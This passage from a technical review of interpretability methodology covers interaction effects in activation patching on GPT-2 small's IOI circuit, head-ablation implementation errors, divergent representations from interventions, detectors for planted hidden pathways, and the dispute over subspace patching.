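The first four rows give T = 0 − 1 − 4 + 5 = 0, so the two outputs combine additively. Yet removing A lowers the answer by only 1, from 5 to 4, because B makes up for 3 of the 4 that A contributed. Removing B lowers the answer by 1 when A is present and by 4 when A is missing and B has recomputed. Conditional co-ablation would therefore identify B as a backup, even though the four-point contrast is zero.

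For a single readout such as the logit difference, the two quantities have a simple relation:

growth in the cost of removing B = B's repair after the change in A − T

In the example this is 3 = 3 − 0. "Repair" is the answer when B recomputes minus the answer when B stays clamped. It can be negative, for instance when B depends on A and contributes less without it. The result of Kadu and colleagues limits the last term for the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but it does not limit the repair term. The repair term contains the main connection between these heads, since the S-inhibition heads act by changing what the name movers attend to.

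Heads further downstream can also compensate without producing a contrast. If a later head always cancels half of what a name mover writes, the name mover's net effect is halved both before and after the upstream change, so T is still zero. Ahmad and colleagues measured nearly linear responses to different doses, which are an example of this kind of compensation. A contrast appears only when the fraction that later heads cancel depends on the upstream head.

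### Interactions within an ordinary patching result

Even patching a single head involves an interaction of the same form. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) treat the head as one component and everything that bypasses it as the other. Each can come from the clean prompt or the donor, which gives four runs.

| | Head's output from the clean prompt | Head's output from the donor |
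|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Clean run | Noising |
| Rest of the model on the donor prompt | Denoising | Donor run |

With the noising effect measured as a fall from the clean run and the denoising effect as a rise from the donor run, the two are related by

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + donor

where the terms on the last line are the logit differences in the four runs. For the logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to compare noising and denoising, the interaction is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that it vanishes when the later computation is linear over the range of the four runs, and that its maximum size shrinks as the clean and donor activations get closer.

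They measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a donor prompt that contained three unrelated names. Restoring the name mover (9, 9) in the donor run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Its interaction was −2.281, so replacing it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. This head therefore ranks 12th by noising, even though it has the largest effect when the rest of the model runs on the donor prompt.

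Ranking by denoising fails for other heads. The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads had almost no effect when restored alone, because their signal that a name is repeated only matters if later heads use it. Nearly all of their noising effect came from the interaction. The documented circuit has 26 heads, and noising ranked all nine of these heads in its top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high.

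The agreement between the noising and denoising rankings depends on the donor prompt. When the donors only swapped the two names, the rank correlation across the heads of GPT-2 small was 0.919. When the donors used three unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Agreement between noising and denoising on closely matched prompts is therefore weak evidence that a head's effect does not depend on the rest of the circuit.

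A negative interaction with the rest of the model does not show which components a head backs up. The four backup name movers that resemble name movers all had negative interactions, but for three of them, (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 10), the noising effect hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers first. Head (9, 0) could not have responded, because it reads the residual stream before any name mover writes to it. Other documented backups did respond. The effect of (10, 2) grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and (11, 2) went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

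Conditional co-ablation's high AUC for the eight backups as a group does not contradict this, because the method scores changes across the whole vocabulary. A head can therefore rank highly without adding to the difference between the two names.

The negative name movers depend strongly on the S-inhibition heads. When (8, 6) was removed, the amount by which (10, 7) lowers the logit difference fell from 1.25 to 0.62, and the amount for (11, 10) fell from 0.83 to 0.41. The negative name movers' outputs were recomputed after the removal, so these drops include the effect of those heads writing less. The drops are therefore compatible with the small contrasts found for name movers with forced outputs.

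Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the donor, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for this gap. Replacing their outputs lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit heads' outputs had already been replaced.

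## Implementation errors, unnatural states and controls

An intervention can go wrong before any later component responds to it. The code may edit something other than the intended component, or the edit may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

At each token, each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer computes a weighted sum of values, which is 64 numbers long. The model concatenates these sums into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by one matrix, the output projection. Each number in the result mixes contributions from all 12 heads, but because the result also has 768 numbers, a programmer might wrongly assume that the first 64 still belong to head 0.

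Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing code, which zeroed a head-sized slice after the projection. To see what goes wrong, suppose a layer has two heads that each write one number, 2 and 3, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference.

| Edit | Numbers before the projection | Numbers after the projection |
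|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 5, −1 |
| Zero the first head before the projection | 0, 3 | 3, −3 |
| Zero the first number after the projection | 2, 3 | 0, −1 |

In the last row, the first head still contributes to the second output, but the second head no longer contributes to the first output. The correct place for the edit is the input to the projection, where positions 64h to 64h + 63 still contain only the output of head h.

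Huang compared the two edits on GPT-2 small with a copying task, in which four words appear, the first three appear again, and the model should supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much each edit lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

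The faulty edit is easy to miss because the program runs normally and the model's output changes. Huang therefore supplies tests to check that the edit zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input, that it leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

A correctly placed ablation can still appear to do nothing if the performance measure doesn't register its effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could make the right word much less probable without changing the model's top prediction. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems because it changes even when the top prediction stays the same.

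Huang used half of the copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Four were in the first two layers, where many later components depend on a head's output. Random heads from the whole model would be a weak comparison, so the controls included sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated one at a time | Average fall in log-probability |
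|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the 1,000 random sets of heads or 1,000 layer-matched sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. But the selected heads may matter for many tasks, not specifically for copying. Their effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, a difference not clearly larger than that for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

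Huang therefore does not claim that these heads perform the copying. Induction heads do this kind of copying, but none of these heads is one of the two induction heads in the IOI circuit. Zero ablation may have favored early heads whose constant output the rest of the model relies on. Mean ablation would help test this explanation, but Huang did not run it.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Combining two ordinary activations can produce one the model never computes. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that coordinate patches can leave the natural region for almost any shape of region. It also measures such divergence in three common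 methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes.

Divergence from natural activations can be harmless. If a weight matrix W maps a change v in the activation h to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the computation that uses W is unaffected. Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim being tested, because a change may leave the final answer the same but still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

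The harmful cases involve a mechanism that the model does not use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "class A" whenever at least one of three units is active. The third unit computes

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is inactive on all the natural examples. One example of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the two gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two inactive. The answer changes to class A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that class A never uses.

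Such a change can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives the expected answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting divergence and repeating interventions in several contexts.

### Detecting a right answer from the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used an unnatural mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created known cases by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit in these pathways activates only when a chosen projection of its input exceeds the highest value found on the test prompts, so it does nothing until an intervention pushes the projection above that value. Switching the units off then shows whether the new answer depended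 on them.

The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen considered only interventions that produced the intended answer, and scored how well each detector identified the ones that depended on a planted pathway. The table gives the range of average AUCs across models, tasks and types of pathway. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Pathways that push single neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
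|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the point of the edit | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations to nearby natural combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations, measured at the point of the edit, was often worse than chance at separating genuine successes from interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway, because the planted-pathway interventions tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit.

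The second detector reruns the edited model with each later MLP neuron's activation clamped to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the lost part depended on unnatural activity. The test works well when single neurons leave their normal ranges, but it is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. Later components may also compensate for the clamping.

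In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The same criterion detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which they did not. The low rate in the unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden mechanisms in which single neurons leave their range, but almost no evidence against those in which they stay within it.

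### Different risks for local and global edits

Neither Grant and colleagues nor Liu and Chen compared local edits with global ones, so the following is reasoning from how the edits work.

A local edit gives components inconsistent versions of the same signal. If a researcher removes the signal of (8, 6) from the input of (9, 9), that head's output changes as if the signal were absent. The name mover (10, 0) then reads both the intact signal and the changed output of (9, 9). Each value may be ordinary on its own, but the two may never occur together in a natural run. This resembles the in-range pathways that Liu and Chen found hard to detect. Clamping a head while changing something upstream carries the same risk.

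A global edit avoids this conflict because every downstream component receives the same changed signal. Its main risk is changing too much. Removing a whole head can remove constants that many components rely on, and subtracting overlapping signals for several edges can remove the shared part twice. Boosting a signal can push it beyond any value it takes naturally. Local boosting carries the same risk, but the unnatural value initially reaches only one head.

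Liu and Chen learned directions in unmodified models, then patched along them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength in the models with planted hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range supplied most of the preference for the new answer in 31% to 77% of successful patches. Half of the planted units had been designed to respond to such overshooting, so these figures are not estimates of how often it happens naturally. In the unmodified models, adding class differences at up to five times their normal size almost never produced an answer that depended on out-of-range neurons.

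### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching along one direction replaces only the activation's projection on that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can create the appearance of a mechanism. This requires a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between the prompts without affecting anything downstream, and a dormant direction, along which activations normally stay constant but could change the answer if they varied. Patching along the sum of the two uses the difference along the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

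Their smallest example takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Without patching, the output is always x, and the third value carries it. If a run with x = 1 is patched from a run with x = 5, patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, although the first value has no influence on the output and the second is always zero without patching.

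Makelov and colleagues found a similar case on the IOI task. They targeted the information about which name comes first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The table shows how much each patch at the last token lowered the logit difference on average, where 100% means it fell to zero.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
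|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the disconnected part of the residual stream direction, which the name movers' queries ignore, made little difference. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway, while the model does use the residual stream direction.

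Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test. They argue that natural activations commonly vary in directions that the next computation ignores, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third value in the small network, which really carries x. Removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that transfers only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

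That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale this vector to length one and patch along it, which transfers the full effect. But patching along the misleading direction in the same way also transfers the full effect, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this example, which still supports the objection that the test does not reliably define an illusion.

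Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes almost half of the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only have learned to return the other answer.

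The two groups agree that the position information is mainly in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues' own DAS direction changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, and about 4% of the time in the MLP. They disagree about what a successful patch means. It is enough to show that researchers can control the answer through a direction. To test whether the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts, patching the whole component is a useful check, and in the MLP it failed to reproduce the effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might still contain two signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because they could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

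A learned direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation and still not be illusory, as in the residual stream here. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the IOI effects added exactly, the rest of the stream would contribute about −17%. The direction's excess effect often arises because training rewards ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess just before the output.

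Franco and Crovella build their signals from the downstream head's own singular vectors, so no part of a signal lies in directions that the head's attention score ignores. This rules out one element of the proposed illusion. The method also does not train the signal directions to change the answer.

### How settings change the selected heads

Mean ablation and patching from a counterfactual prompt may select different heads even when both are implemented correctly. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every IOI prompt but averages 4 on ordinary text. Replacing its output with the ordinary-text average changes it by 6, while patching from another IOI prompt changes nothing. In Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked components similarly but not identically, so they could select different ones.

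The choice of donor also affects the results. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that swapping the names in an IOI prompt and changing its template can make different heads appear necessary, though they did not measure this on IOI. In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, rarer words gave systematically larger circuits, with no reliable sign of a different mechanism.

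The same edit can lead to different conclusions under different metrics. Patching the MLP direction studied by Makelov and colleagues substantially changes the logit difference but rarely changes the answer, so the direction looks important only by the first metric. The choice of metric also explains why ACDC missed the negative name movers.

The rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads can also affect the measured overlap between circuits. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from dense and sparse transformers that predict proof steps. The top ten heads overlapped strongly under a fixed rule, but much less when ties were broken at random.

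### What to look for in a published experiment

A reader should expect five pieces of information:

- The location of the edit, including the token and whether the edit comes before or after the output projection and layer normalisation. A test of the code should confirm that nothing else changed at that point.
- The replacement value and the prompts it came from. If the conclusion depends on a donor or an average, a second reasonable choice should give a similar result.
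- The size of the edit relative to natural variation in the same direction. An edit can barely turn the residual stream and still be extreme along one direction: removing 1 unit is a large change if that projection normally varies by only 0.2. Comparisons between methods should also use the same range of strengths. Kadu and colleagues found that joint patching seemed to constrain some hypotheses less well than separate patching in 105 of 185 runs, but in only 9 after they matched the ranges.
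- Controls that match the real edit in size, number of components and layer, as well as random directions where the claim concerns a signal. Researchers should select components on one set of prompts and test them on another, with a second task if they claim that the components are specific to the first.
- The spread across prompts, not only the average. An average change of −0.5 could mean −0.5 on every prompt, or −2 on half of them and +1 on the rest. In Kadu and colleagues' replication, the median interaction for every template was below 1% of the range of the name mover's effect, but one individual run reached 6.86%.
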